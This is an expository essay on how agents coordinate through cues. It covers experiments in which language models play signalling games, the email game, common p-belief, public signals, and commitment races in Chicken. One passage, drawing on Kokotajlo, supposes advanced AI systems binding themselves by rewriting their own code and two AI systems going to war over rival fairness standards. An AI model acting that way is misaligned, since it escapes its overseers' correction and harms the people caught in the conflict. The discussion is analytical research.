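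"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both earn 10 if the players share them, and a symmetry swaps the two. Removing the wall earns −5 + 10 = 5 without any convention. If q is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and he always guesses, signalling is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is more than 5 only if q is above 3/4. For strangers with no reason to prefer either convention, q is 1/2, so the light does not help them.

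Many of the models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean cat, and did well when paired with itself. In one game it acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither convention was better, then matched the active option to the first animal listed. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light was a kind of warning and guessed dog. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob couldn't use it to identify the animal. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

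Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. This could have helped, since a copy with a settled idea of the natural convention should be able to earn 10. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. When the two small models saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95 per cent. The models seem to have become more confident that a shared convention existed without having one. Being copies isn't enough here, because Alice and Bob face different questions, and each has to work out what it would have done in the other role.

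More reasoning had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so 74 per cent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6 to 11 per cent. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 as reasoning effort rose, because it more often reasoned its way to a convention that its partner didn't share. The study doesn't include the GPT-6 models.

### When names help and when they compete

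The models that wrote programs often sorted the options to find a convention, but they often disagreed about the order. Many paired the cat with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with "off", as does strict alphabetical order. Translation can also change the order. In German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*), so an agent that turns the light on for the first animal would use the opposite code from its English-speaking partner.

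Alphabetical order worked very well in another game, Tiny Hanabi. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can reveal which by choosing action A or C. In the version that Hayler and colleagues adapted for the study, either pairing of cards with actions can earn 10, and a safe action, B, earns 8. Nearly all the programs paired A with 1 and C with 2. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 when they played together, more than any label-free policy could have guaranteed.

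The same habit did harm in the original version of the game. In that version, only one code earns 10 every time, and it pairs A with 2 and C with 1, so agents that ignored the names would have only one best code to find. Some of the programs found it, but others used the alphabetical code. Programs by different models averaged 6.48, less than the safe action's payoff of 8.

Hayler and colleagues used a lever game to test whether models follow a lever's description or its payoff. One lever pays 1.01, more than any other, and the description marks a different lever with a "big red arrow". Either lever works if everyone chooses it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one that paid most, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. The other models switched between the two. So a lever that stands out for its payoff is a safe choice only among agents that look at payoffs first.

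Ignoring names can also discard meanings that strangers share. In the game Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to identify a target card in the other's. Showing an identical card is the obvious hint, but only to players who recognise that the two cards are alike. In a test of four models that chose one action at a time, all gave the hint a person would give in the simpler situations, and did so 94 per cent of the time in the hardest one. The programs did poorly because they ignored the resemblance and relied on elaborate codes based on sorted positions. One of the models that usually played well made the same mistake. When its partner showed card 1C to indicate 1C, it inferred from the sorted hands that the target was 2A.

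### A shared statement of principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that independent developers agree to put in their agents' prompts. Under their handwritten version, an agent must reject any plan that uses a signalling convention it could swap for an equivalent one, or a division of roles it could reverse. This is close to the symmetry test in ordinary English. It also fits the looser setting that Treutlein and colleagues suggested, because the developers share a principle but no code.

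In Cat and Dog, the statement worked almost perfectly for agents that chose one action at a time. The researchers paired four models in every combination for five games each. The pairs averaged about 3.3 without the statement and exactly 5 with it, because Alice removed the wall every time. Examples of good coordination in other games raised the average only to about 4.3. Programs written by different models improved from −0.51 to 4.46.

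The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. When each model played with itself, the statement reduced the rate of serious failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It didn't improve scores in a small version of Hanabi. In a game where two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, it prevented most of Grok's disasters, but the players then kept waiting for each other to go first.

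The clearest cost appeared when Alice and Bob played ten rounds of a game like Cat and Dog. They could earn 100 by signalling correctly every time, or 50 by always choosing the equivalent of removing the wall. Results for models playing with themselves were:

| | Without statement | With statement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 |

With the statement, the models did not signal in any of the ten rounds, even though Bob could have learned from each round how to read the next. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination, and consider it better than relying on conventions that may fail badly.

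The comparison overstates how much strangers lose, because a model playing with itself is more likely to share conventions with its partner. Programs by different models averaged 25 in this game without the statement and 36 with it, though results varied widely between models. These programs' attempts at signalling did worse than the safe option would have.

Agents can still establish a convention over many rounds without relying on arbitrary labels. In a harder version of the game, Alice doesn't know which signal her button will show to Bob, so a shared order of names can't help at first. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program in which Alice sticks to one code and Bob declines to guess in the first round. He then sees the correct answer, learns what the signal meant and guesses correctly in the remaining nine rounds. This use of precedent, which Crawford and Haller described, earns 90.5 in total,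 far more than the 50 from the safe option. But Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a program that spends two rounds learning the code in a different way, and the two programs are incompatible. Programs by different models averaged only 51 in this version.

The researchers also had a language model search for a better statement by repeatedly editing and testing candidates. The best one is an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It is about a third as long as the handwritten statement, and Grok 4.1 Fast did better with it across the games. It seems better suited to the problem, because agents following it consider whether a partner is likely to understand and don't have to reject every convention that has an equivalent alternative.

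Whether to ignore names therefore depends on how likely the agents are to share them and how much harm a misunderstanding would do. In Cat and Dog, a convention has to be shared three times in four to be worth using. A model's judgment that a convention is natural is poor evidence that other agents share it, since Gemini and GPT-5.2 judged different conventions natural. A common standard is much better evidence. Two radios that follow Coordinated Universal Time agree on which minutes are even, while two that count minutes from their own start-up may not. The radios on Coordinated Universal Time can safely use a rule that mentions even minutes, although the payoffs are the same in even and odd minutes.

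## When agents misread a cue, or the cue misleads them all

Suppose two radios share a channel by transmitting in alternate minutes of Coordinated Universal Time. If A's clock is one second ahead of B's, then for one second in every minute either both radios transmit and collide, or neither does and the channel is idle. If the broadcast that sets both clocks is wrong by a minute, the radios still take turns because their clocks agree. Differing readings are a problem for any agents that coordinate by a cue, but a shared error is a problem only if their actions must also suit the true state of the world.

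### Readings on either side of a threshold

Many cues, such as temperature, are continuous, so a rule that uses one to choose between actions needs a threshold. The forum post *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* shows what can happen at that threshold. Two agents each choose X or Y. Both get 1 if they both choose X, u if they both choose Y, and 0 if they differ, where u is between 0 and 2. The agents can make a plan before they learn about u but can't talk afterwards. Each then gets its own reading of u, with an independent error equally likely to be anywhere between −e and e.

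The natural plan is for each agent to choose Y if its reading is above 1. This always works if the true value u is further from 1 than the maximum reading error e. But if u is exactly 1, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so the agents disagree half the time, however accurate their instruments are. Better instruments only narrow the range of values around 1 where the agents can disagree.

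No other plan avoids the problem if the agents choose independently given their readings. A small change in u only slightly changes the readings A is likely to get, so A's overall probability of choosing Y varies continuously with u. If that probability is below 1/2 when u is 0 and above 1/2 when u is 2, it equals 1/2 somewhere in between. At that value of u, B can't match A more than half the time. If A favours Y when u is 0, or X when u is 2, the agents do badly at that value. Every plan therefore falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible payoff at some value of u.

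The post is named after the fable of an ass that starves because it stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote *Buridan’s Principle* in 1984 about the same problem for a single decision maker, which may take longer and longer to choose as its options get closer to equal. He found that psychologists were unaware of this. One had derived a formula in which decision time goes to infinity when two options are equal, but had then drawn a finite curve through the data. Agents that must act by a deadline can't keep deliberating, so they risk making mismatched choices instead of late ones.

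The post's solution is to add a second cue, a random number that both agents see, and use it to set the threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L that contains both readings. The agents disagree only if it falls between their readings, which has a probability equal to the gap between the readings divided by L. The gap g between two independent points on an interval of length 2e has density (2e − g)/(2e²), so its average is 2e/3. The probability of disagreement is therefore

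(2e/3)/L = 2e/(3L).

With e = 0.01 and L = 1, this is 0.67 per cent. It is even lower if some readings fall outside the range, because the threshold can't separate them there.

A wide range does no harm if the cue doesn't affect payoffs, as when two friends use the temperature to choose between equally good meeting places. But in the post's game, a wide range means that both agents sometimes choose the worse option. The post balances this risk against the risk of disagreement by setting the width of the range, L, to 2√e. With e = 0.01, the range runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and the agents disagree at most 3.3 per cent of the time. The post proves that their expected payoff is never more than 0.21 below the best possible, and the largest actual shortfall is about 0.05.

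The derivation assumes that the threshold is independent of the quantity u. If an adversary could see the threshold before choosing u, it would put u exactly on the threshold, and the agents would again disagree half the time. Commenters on the post argued about whether the random number must come after u. The order doesn't matter as long as whatever determines u doesn't depend on the number.

Agents that know how u is distributed don't need a random threshold. If u is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L, a fixed threshold well inside that range gives the same average rate of disagreement, 2e/(3L). A random threshold keeps the rate this low at every value of u, including one chosen by an adversary. The post compares it to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that can pick its dividing points at random so that no ordering of the data is reliably slow to sort. The agents must also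 read the random number identically, so a list of digits they both received in advance is better than a dial they each have to read.

### When an agent can't be sure the other saw the cue

An agent that reads a cue exactly may still fail to coordinate if it doesn't know whether the other agent has read it exactly too. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows how serious this problem can be, using a game closely related to an old puzzle about two generals. Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) works through a version of the puzzle with explicit payoffs.

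Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. Only the first general can tell whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, he sends a messenger to tell the second. The second sends back a confirmation, the first confirms that he received it, and so on until a messenger gets lost. A general who stays put gets 0. A general who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is unprepared and the other general attacks too, and otherwise loses, say, 10. Suppose the enemy is prepared one time in ten and each messenger has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost.

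A simple plan seems to work well. The first general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks if he has received at least one message. They attack together 89.1 per cent of the time, and one attacks alone only 0.9 per cent of the time. But the plan unravels if each general does what is best for himself:

1. If the second general has received no message, the probability that the enemy is prepared is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 per cent. He stays put.
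2. If the first general has sent a message and received no confirmation, either his message or the confirmation got lost. The confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived, so a lost message is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 50.3 per cent. In that case the second general stays put, so attacking is too risky, and the first general stays put as well.
3. If the second general has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, it is slightly more likely than not that the first general never got the confirmation. By step 2 the first general would then stay put, so the second does too.

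The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so the generals never attack. Making the messengers more reliable doesn't help, because a lost message is always slightly more likely than a lost confirmation. *Faulty Communication* finds that the conclusion also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

Morris and Shin point out that generals who simply follow orders would not have this problem. The unravelling also depends on who loses when an attack fails. In the game above, a general who stays put loses nothing when the other attacks alone. Suppose instead that both lose 10 whenever either attacks alone, so their payoffs are always the same. If the second general is following the simple plan, a first general without a confirmation now expects about −4.5 from attacking and −5.0 from staying put, so he attacks. A team of robots with a shared payoff can therefore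 keep to the simple plan.

Generals with separate payoffs do far better with a cue that reaches each of them directly, even if each sometimes misses it, than with a long exchange of nearly perfect messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a flare goes up when the enemy is unprepared, and each general independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing it. A general who sees it is 99 per cent sure that the other did too. He expects 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 from attacking if the other attacks on seeing the flare. With these payoffs, attacking is worthwhile as long as the chance of missing the flare is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

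Letting each agent glimpse the other's observations can also stop the unravelling. In Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015), *Observing Each Other's Observations in a Bayesian Coordination Game*, each player sees its own message count and gets a slightly unreliable view of the other's. The players can then coordinate on the risky action again, and this works best when one relies mainly on its own count and the other mainly on its view of that count. If a player who takes the risk alone loses twice what success would earn, this arrangement holds even if the view is wrong up to about one time in five. (The paper's formula allows one in three, but it seems to have a minus sign where there should be a plus.) Identical agents would still need a cue to assign these two roles.

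### Common p-belief

Neither the flare nor the chain of messages creates common knowledge, so some weaker condition must separate them. Monderer and Samet (1989) defined one, common p-belief, in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief among a group of agents if each agent assigns it a probability of at least p, assigns a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end.

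It is easier to check this with a p-evident event than by following the endless series. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened that would lead everyone to believe the fact with probability at least p. "Both generals saw the flare" is 0.99-evident, because a general who saw it is 99 per cent sure that the other did. So when both have seen the flare, it is common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared.

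The chain of messages contains no such event. One candidate is "at least ten messages arrived". If exactly ten did, the sender of the tenth has received no reply and thinks his message probably got lost. He therefore gives the event a probability below 1/2, even though it happened. The same is true of any other number, so the enemy's unpreparedness never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, however many messages arrive.

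How high p must be depends on the payoffs. A general who believes with probability p that the other will attack expects p − 10(1 − p) from attacking, which is positive if p is above 10/11. Morris and Shin explain that in games with finitely many players and actions, agents with their own interests can coordinate nearly as well as they could with common knowledge if and only if they have common p-belief with p close enough to 1.

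Common p-belief also limits how far agents' estimates can differ. Monderer and Samet showed that if agents start from the same probabilities and their current estimates of the chance of rain are common p-belief, those estimates differ by at most 2(1 − p). *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) tightened this bound to 1 − p, which is 5 percentage points when p = 0.95.

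Coordination is more fragile when agents choose from a continuous range of actions. In Morris and Shin's example, each agent wants to match the others' actions as closely as possible, and the best action for the group varies with circumstances. The agents can always take the best action if the circumstances are common knowledge, but with only common p-belief they take the same action whatever the circumstances, however close p is to 1.

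The same thing happened to the two players who chose numbers from 0 to 100. Their signals disagreed one time in ten, so both ended up at 50. If they could choose only 0 or 100, neither could move towards the middle. Each would do best to follow its own signal, and they would match 90 per cent of the time.

### How small private errors select the safer equilibrium

Small differences between readings can also determine which equilibrium agents choose. Suppose two agents each decide whether to join a project. Joining pays x if the other joins and x − 1 if it doesn't, and staying out pays 0. If both know that x is 0.4, they can both join and get 0.4 each, or both stay out, and either outcome is an equilibrium. Staying out is safer, because an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out expects 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 from joining.

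Suppose each agent reads x with a small private error and considered all nearby values about equally likely beforehand. An agent whose reading is well above 1 joins whatever the other does, and one whose reading is well below 0 stays out. In between, suppose both agents join when their readings are above some cutoff k. An agent whose reading is exactly k thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects a payoff of k − 1/2 from joining. The only stable cutoff is 1/2, because agents would expect to gain by joining slightly below any higher cutoff and to lose by joining at any lower one.

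When x is 0.4 and the errors are small, both agents therefore stay out, although each is almost certain that both would gain by joining. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved in 1993 that this happens in two-player, two-action games of this kind. In Grafenhofer and Kuhle's summary, the game has a single equilibrium, the risk-dominant (safer) one, once private signals are precise enough.

The result gives agents a rule they never had to agree on, but by following it they lose the gains from joining when x is between 0 and 1/2. Grafenhofer and Kuhle also cite work showing that several equilibria return if the agents see a public signal that is precise enough compared with their private ones. For example, if both read x from the same display, each knows what the other has read, and joining at 0.4 is an equilibrium again. Two agents may therefore coordinate better by sharing a mediocre instrument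 than by each using a good one.

### When everyone relies on the same inaccurate signal

A shared instrument has the opposite drawback because its errors affect every agent at once. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analyse agents that want their actions to suit the world and to match each other. Their model resembles a newspaper beauty contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. The economist John Maynard Keynes used such a contest to describe financial markets.

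A large number of agents each choose a number. Each wants to be close to an unknown true value, and also close to the numbers the others choose. The parameter r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the motive to match. An agent's best choice is

(1 − r) · (its estimate of the true value) + r · (its estimate of the average choice).

Every agent sees the same public signal y, with precision a, and agent i also sees a private signal xᵢ, with precision b. Precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error. An agent that cared only about accuracy would estimate the true value as (ay + bxᵢ)/(a + b), giving the public signal a weight of a/(a + b).

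Suppose all the other agents give the public signal a weight w. Their private errors cancel out on average, so agent i expects the average choice to be w · y + (1 − w) · (its estimate of the true value). When it puts this into its best choice, the total weight it gives the public signal is

(1 − rw) · a/(a + b) + rw.

In equilibrium this must also equal w, which gives

w = a/(a + b(1 − r)).

If the signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, w is 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the agents cared only about accuracy. A public signal that is 3 too high then shifts the average choice by 2 instead of 1.5. The agents are reasoning correctly when they rely more on the public signal, because they can predict each other's choices better from it than from an equally precise private signal.

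Morris and Shin measure the agents' welfare by how close their choices are to the true value. The average squared error is

(a + b(1 − r)²)/(a + b(1 − r))².

It always falls as private signals become more precise. But it rises with the precision of the public signal if a is less than b(2r − 1)(1 − r). This is possible only if r is above 0.5, and since (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones. With r = 0.75, where the range is widest, and b = 1:

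| Precision of public signal | Weight on public signal | Average squared error | Error if agents cared only about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In this example, a public signal is worse than none if it is less than half as precise as the private signals. Morris and Shin relate this to the release of official statistics. Australia, for instance, switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought noise in the monthly figures was making markets too volatile.

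Many readers took the result as an argument against transparency. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that it supports transparency, because more public information is good except in very special circumstances. He added that a public signal as precise as the private ones always leaves agents better off than no public signal. This follows from the formulas, because the public signal does more good than harm whenever a is above b(2r − 1), and 2r − 1 is always less than 1.

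The result also depends on matching having no value to the group. In the model, an agent that gets closer to the others gains only what the rest lose, so the matching payoffs cancel out. Agents that coordinate for practical reasons usually gain from matching. If their losses from mismatching count in full, the best weight for the group is a(1 + r)/(a(1 + r) + b(1 − r)). With equal precisions and r = 0.5, this is 3/4, so the 2/3 that agents choose in equilibrium would be too low.

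If instead only the agents' average choice matters, as it might to a central bank, they should mostly ignore the public signal. For 100 agents whose private signals are each as precise as the public one, the best weight on the public signal is 1/101, because averaging cancels most of the private error but none of the public error. Morris and Shin show that agents who want to differ from each other rely more on their private signals than accuracy alone would justify, because those signals set them apart.

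People seem to overreact to public signals less than the theory predicts. In laboratory versions of the game, Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann found that people gave the public signal more weight than an equally precise private one, but less than they would in equilibrium. Their choices were roughly those of people who reason two steps ahead. With r = 0.75 and equal precisions, someone who assumes that the others care only about accuracy should give the public signal a weight of 0.69, while the equilibrium weight is 0.80. This weaker reaction can remove the harm altogether. In the table's worst case, where the public signal has a precision of 0.125, such people would give it a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.33. Their average squared error would be 0.94, slightly lower than with no public signal.

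### Cues that are hard to misread

If agents only need to match or take turns, a cue doesn't have to be accurate as long as they all read it the same way. They should prefer a cue with few values that are far apart. If a lamp is always at either 0 or 5 volts and each agent measures it to within 0.01 volts, a threshold at 2.5 volts never separates their readings. Temperature has no such gap, so readings from two thermometers with the same accuracy will sometimes fall on opposite sides of the threshold, wherever it is.

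Dividing a continuous quantity more finely creates more thresholds at which agents can disagree. If the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, agents that divide this range into k equal parts have k − 1 thresholds. As long as the parts are wider than the errors, the agents disagree with probability 2e(k − 1)/3. At e = 0.01, this is 0.67 per cent with two parts and 6 per cent with ten. A cue can still have many values if the agents count them instead of measuring them. For example, 64 radios needed 567 values to share one channel fairly. It would be hard to read that many values off a thermometer, but the radios could easily get them by numbering the minutes.

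Leaving a gap between the values that trigger different actions helps only under certain conditions. Two friends might agree to meet at the station below 19 degrees and in the park above 21, and to stay at home in between. They now have two temperatures at which they may act differently instead of one, because at exactly 19 degrees one friend may go to the station while the other stays at home. The gap is useful if the temperature is rarely near either edge, or if one friend going out alone does less harm than both going to different places.

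The radios can leave a gap between turns because an idle channel does less harm than a collision. If each radio starts transmitting half a second after its own minute begins and stops half a second before that minute ends, clocks that differ by up to a second never cause a collision. This leaves the channel idle for one second in every sixty.

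## Cues between agents with conflicting interests

Both radios benefit from avoiding collisions, but each would also benefit from getting more than half the minutes. When interests conflict, an agent may try to get the outcome it prefers by refusing all others. The other agent must then decide whether to give in.

### Why it can be costly to respond to a rival

In Aumann's version of Chicken, drivers A and B get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose B pulls off its steering wheel and throws it out the window, where A can see it. A can now get 2 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so it chooses its best reply and swerves. But B threw the wheel away only because it expected A to do this. If B had expected A to go straight regardless, it would have kept the wheel and swerved.

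In the forum post *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in. Each therefore wants to commit itself before the other does, but if both commit in ignorance of each other, the outcome is bad for both. An agent commits first in this sense if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. It may learn of that commitment just by thinking about how the other reasons. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem, but thinks it might be a very serious one for advanced AI systems, which could bind themselves by changing their own code.

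A fair coin doesn't remove the temptation to commit to going straight. If neither driver has committed, the coin decides who goes straight, and each averages 4.5. Before the toss, each can commit to going straight without knowing whether the other is doing the same. If B commits with probability q, A expects 7(1 − q) from committing and 4.5(1 − q) + 2q from waiting, so committing is better when q is below 5/9. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 5/9, they crash 31 per cent of the time, and each averages about 3.1.

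A commitment influences a rival only if the rival sees it or predicts it. Agents that can't observe each other's actions are therefore exposed to commitment races only to the extent that they can predict each other, for example because each has a copy of the other's program. An agent could make itself unpredictable by acting on random numbers from a physical source, but then it couldn't deter anyone.

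### Learning about a rival and keeping bargaining power

An agent can protect itself by deciding how to treat committed rivals before it meets any. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it acts on the plan that looked best before it received its latest information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks an agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, planning to pay is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

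In Chicken, an agent faces a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. If it lets its action depend on its rival's, it can avoid a crash, but it gives the rival some control over its action. If it ignores its rival, it keeps its bargaining power but may act on a mistaken belief, for instance that most other drivers are timid. Two updateless agents that start with that belief may both plan to go straight, and crash.

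Defenders of updateless agents reply that such an agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Critics accept this but say that the earlier self still had to use the beliefs it held then to decide which facts its later actions should depend on. Agents with different beliefs may have made incompatible decisions. The critics also doubt that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A better Go program is more likely to beat a person, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, agents that become better at finding agreements also become better at finding ways to take slightly more than their share.

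In one proposed design, an agent, A, first tries to coordinate on a plan it considers fair, such as giving each driver an even chance of being the one who goes straight. If A discovers that its rival has committed to going straight, it sometimes goes straight too, often enough that the rival would have done better to coordinate. If A goes straight with probability s, a committed rival's expected payoff is 7(1 − s), which is less than the 4.5 it would average under the even-chance plan if s is above 5/14, or about 36 per cent. At that rate, A's own average against a committed rival is about 1.3, compared with 2 if it always swerved.

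Critics of this design ask why A would still want to accept that loss once it knows that B can't turn back. B might also have committed to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Supporters answer that how an agent makes decisions is itself a strategic choice, because a driver known to swerve for committed rivals will meet many of them. Both sides seem right, since the policy helps A only if rivals consider it before they commit.

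### The case for an environmental cue

A cue that neither agent controls seems to offer a way out of the race:

1. Neither agent can change the cue's value.
2. If an agent acts on the cue and ignores what its rival has done, the rival therefore can't change its action by committing.
3. A fair cue gives each agent the same chance of the better role.
4. Both agents could therefore accept the cue in preference to a race.

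This argument is an inference from the theory of correlated equilibrium, and Kokotajlo doesn't make it. Its second premise is demanding because the agent must follow the cue even when its rival has visibly committed. Suppose A goes straight on heads and swerves on tails, whatever B does. If B always goes straight, it gets 7 on tails and 0 on heads, when they crash. That averages 3.5, less than the 4.5 B would get by following the coin. But if A abandons the coin whenever it sees that B has thrown out its steering wheel, B can get 7 every time by doing so.

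Following the coin regardless is costly against drivers whom nothing deters. Against a driver who always goes straight, A averages 1 by following the coin and 2 by always swerving. Suppose that a fraction f of A's rivals go straight whatever A does, and that the rest choose their best reply to A's policy. By following the coin, A averages

f · 1 + (1 − f) · 4.5.

If A always yields to a committed rival, all its rivals go straight and A gets 2. Following the coin is better if f is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

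### Contests over the rule

Even if both agents could accept a fair cue, each would prefer one that favours it. Any public cue that picks one driver to go straight supports an equilibrium, even if it picks one driver far more often than the other. If it picks A with probability w, A's average payoff is 2 + 5w and B's is 7 − 5w. The choice of cue therefore divides a total payoff of 9 between the drivers, and they can race to commit to a cue just as they could race to throw out their steering wheels.

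Agents that consider only fair cues have an easier problem. Every fair cue gives each driver 4.5, so choosing among them is a matching game in which neither driver has a favourite. Focal points are most useful in such games, because even small payoff differences weaken them.

However, agents may disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing anyone who demands too much. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from an agreement. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two systems eventually meet and go to war.

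The two standards can differ. Suppose two radios, A and B, have ten hours of channel time to divide, and each gains in proportion to the hours it uses. B has only five hours of data to send. The Nash solution gives them five hours each. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of its maximum, which is 6 hours 40 minutes for A and 3 hours 20 minutes for B. If A applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, their claims add up to 11 hours 40 minutes, and each claims more than the other's standard allows.

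Agents that already know the cue's value have another reason to disagree. If the coin shows heads, A will favour the rule "A goes straight on heads" and B will favour the reverse. Either rule would have been fair before the toss, but choosing a rule now means choosing who goes straight. Clocks and calendars always have this problem in a single encounter, because anyone can work out their future values. The agents should therefore agree on the rule first and then apply it to a value that nobody can predict yet.

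The rule should also treat the two sides alike, so that the agents don't have to choose between it and the same rule with the sides swapped. A role cue can make this possible. Suppose each driver knows both cars' serial numbers, which run from 0 to 99, and both drivers will see a number drawn at random from the same range. They could let the car whose serial number is nearer the drawn number go straight. This rule names neither car, but it favours cars with serial numbers near the middle of the range, so car 50 beats car 10 in 69 of the 100 possible draws. If distance is measured round a dial instead, with 99 next to 0, each car wins 49 draws and they tie in two.

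Designers could give such a rule to agents that can't communicate by agreeing on a standard in advance, but that only moves the communication to an earlier stage. Without a standard, each agent would have to ask which rule it would have chosen before it knew the draw or which car it was in, which is updateless reasoning again. Identical reasoners would arrive at the same rule, but different reasoners might choose fair rules that use different draws. Each driver would then go straight half the time, independently of the other, and average (6 + 7 + 2 + 0)/4 = 3.75, less than the 4.5 from a shared coin. Neither driver can check that the other chose its rule before seeing the draw.

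### Who produces the cue

Even if neither driver in a game of Chicken can control the weather, whoever runs the weather station can change the reading they rely on. A driver who would otherwise lose gains 5 if the cue is changed, getting 7 instead of 2. A widely used cue is easier to agree on, but there is also more to gain from manipulating it. If one published number settles a thousand such contests, a company that would win all of them at the same value of that number could gain up to 5,000 by rigging it.

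Agents may keep following a cue after someone has corrupted it. Suppose A secretly raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. A then averages 5 and B averages 4, but B still does best to swerve whenever the cue favours A. B could discover the bias only from the record, and this would be slow because even after 100 rounds, a 60–40 split is only two standard deviations from an even one.

Combining sources makes manipulation harder. Suppose the cue is whether the sum of two published digits is odd or even. If one digit is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the other is, then so is the sum. Someone who controls the other digit can't influence the result if they must set it before seeing the first. However, the agents must read both digits correctly, so adding a source also adds an opportunity for error.

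### Teams that face an adversary

An opponent can also defeat a cue just by reading it and predicting what the agents will do. An example is the earlier game with n teammates instead of two. The teammates win if they all choose the same side and their opponent guesses the other side.

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium for such games in 1997. The teammates have identical payoffs and randomise independently, using the probabilities that give the team the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the adversary does. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows those probabilities, and that no other equilibrium of the game is better for the team.

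Let pᵢ be the probability that teammate i goes left. The team wins with probability p₁p₂…pₙ if the adversary guesses right, and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) if it guesses left. The adversary makes whichever guess gives the smaller number. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the two numbers multiply to at most 1/4ⁿ, so the smaller one is at most 1/2ⁿ. The teammates reach that limit by tossing fair coins. The advantage of a shared, hidden coin therefore grows with the size of the team:

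| Teammates | Private coins | Shared coin, hidden from adversary | Shared coin, visible to adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the last column, the adversary is assumed to know the team's rule, so the team needs randomness that its members share and the adversary can't see.

With such a cue, the team can act as a single player, so the game becomes an ordinary two-sided contest. This depends on the teammates having identical payoffs, according to *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025). The cue can also make planning easier. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that the best plan without correlation is hard to compute and may require irrational probabilities, even with two teammates.

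A cue that sometimes leaks can still be useful. Suppose the adversary sees the shared coin with probability r and otherwise guesses at random. A team of n agents then wins with probability (1 − r)/2, which is better than using private coins if r is below 1 − 2/2ⁿ. This limit is 50 per cent for two teammates and about 94 per cent for five.

An adversary can usually observe the time and weather as easily as the team can. The team could keep its rule for responding to these cues secret, but an adversary that watches for long enough may work it out. A safer method is to give the teammates a secret list of random digits in advance and have them use the time to choose a digit from it. The adversary can read the clock without learning the digit, as long as the team never reuses the list.

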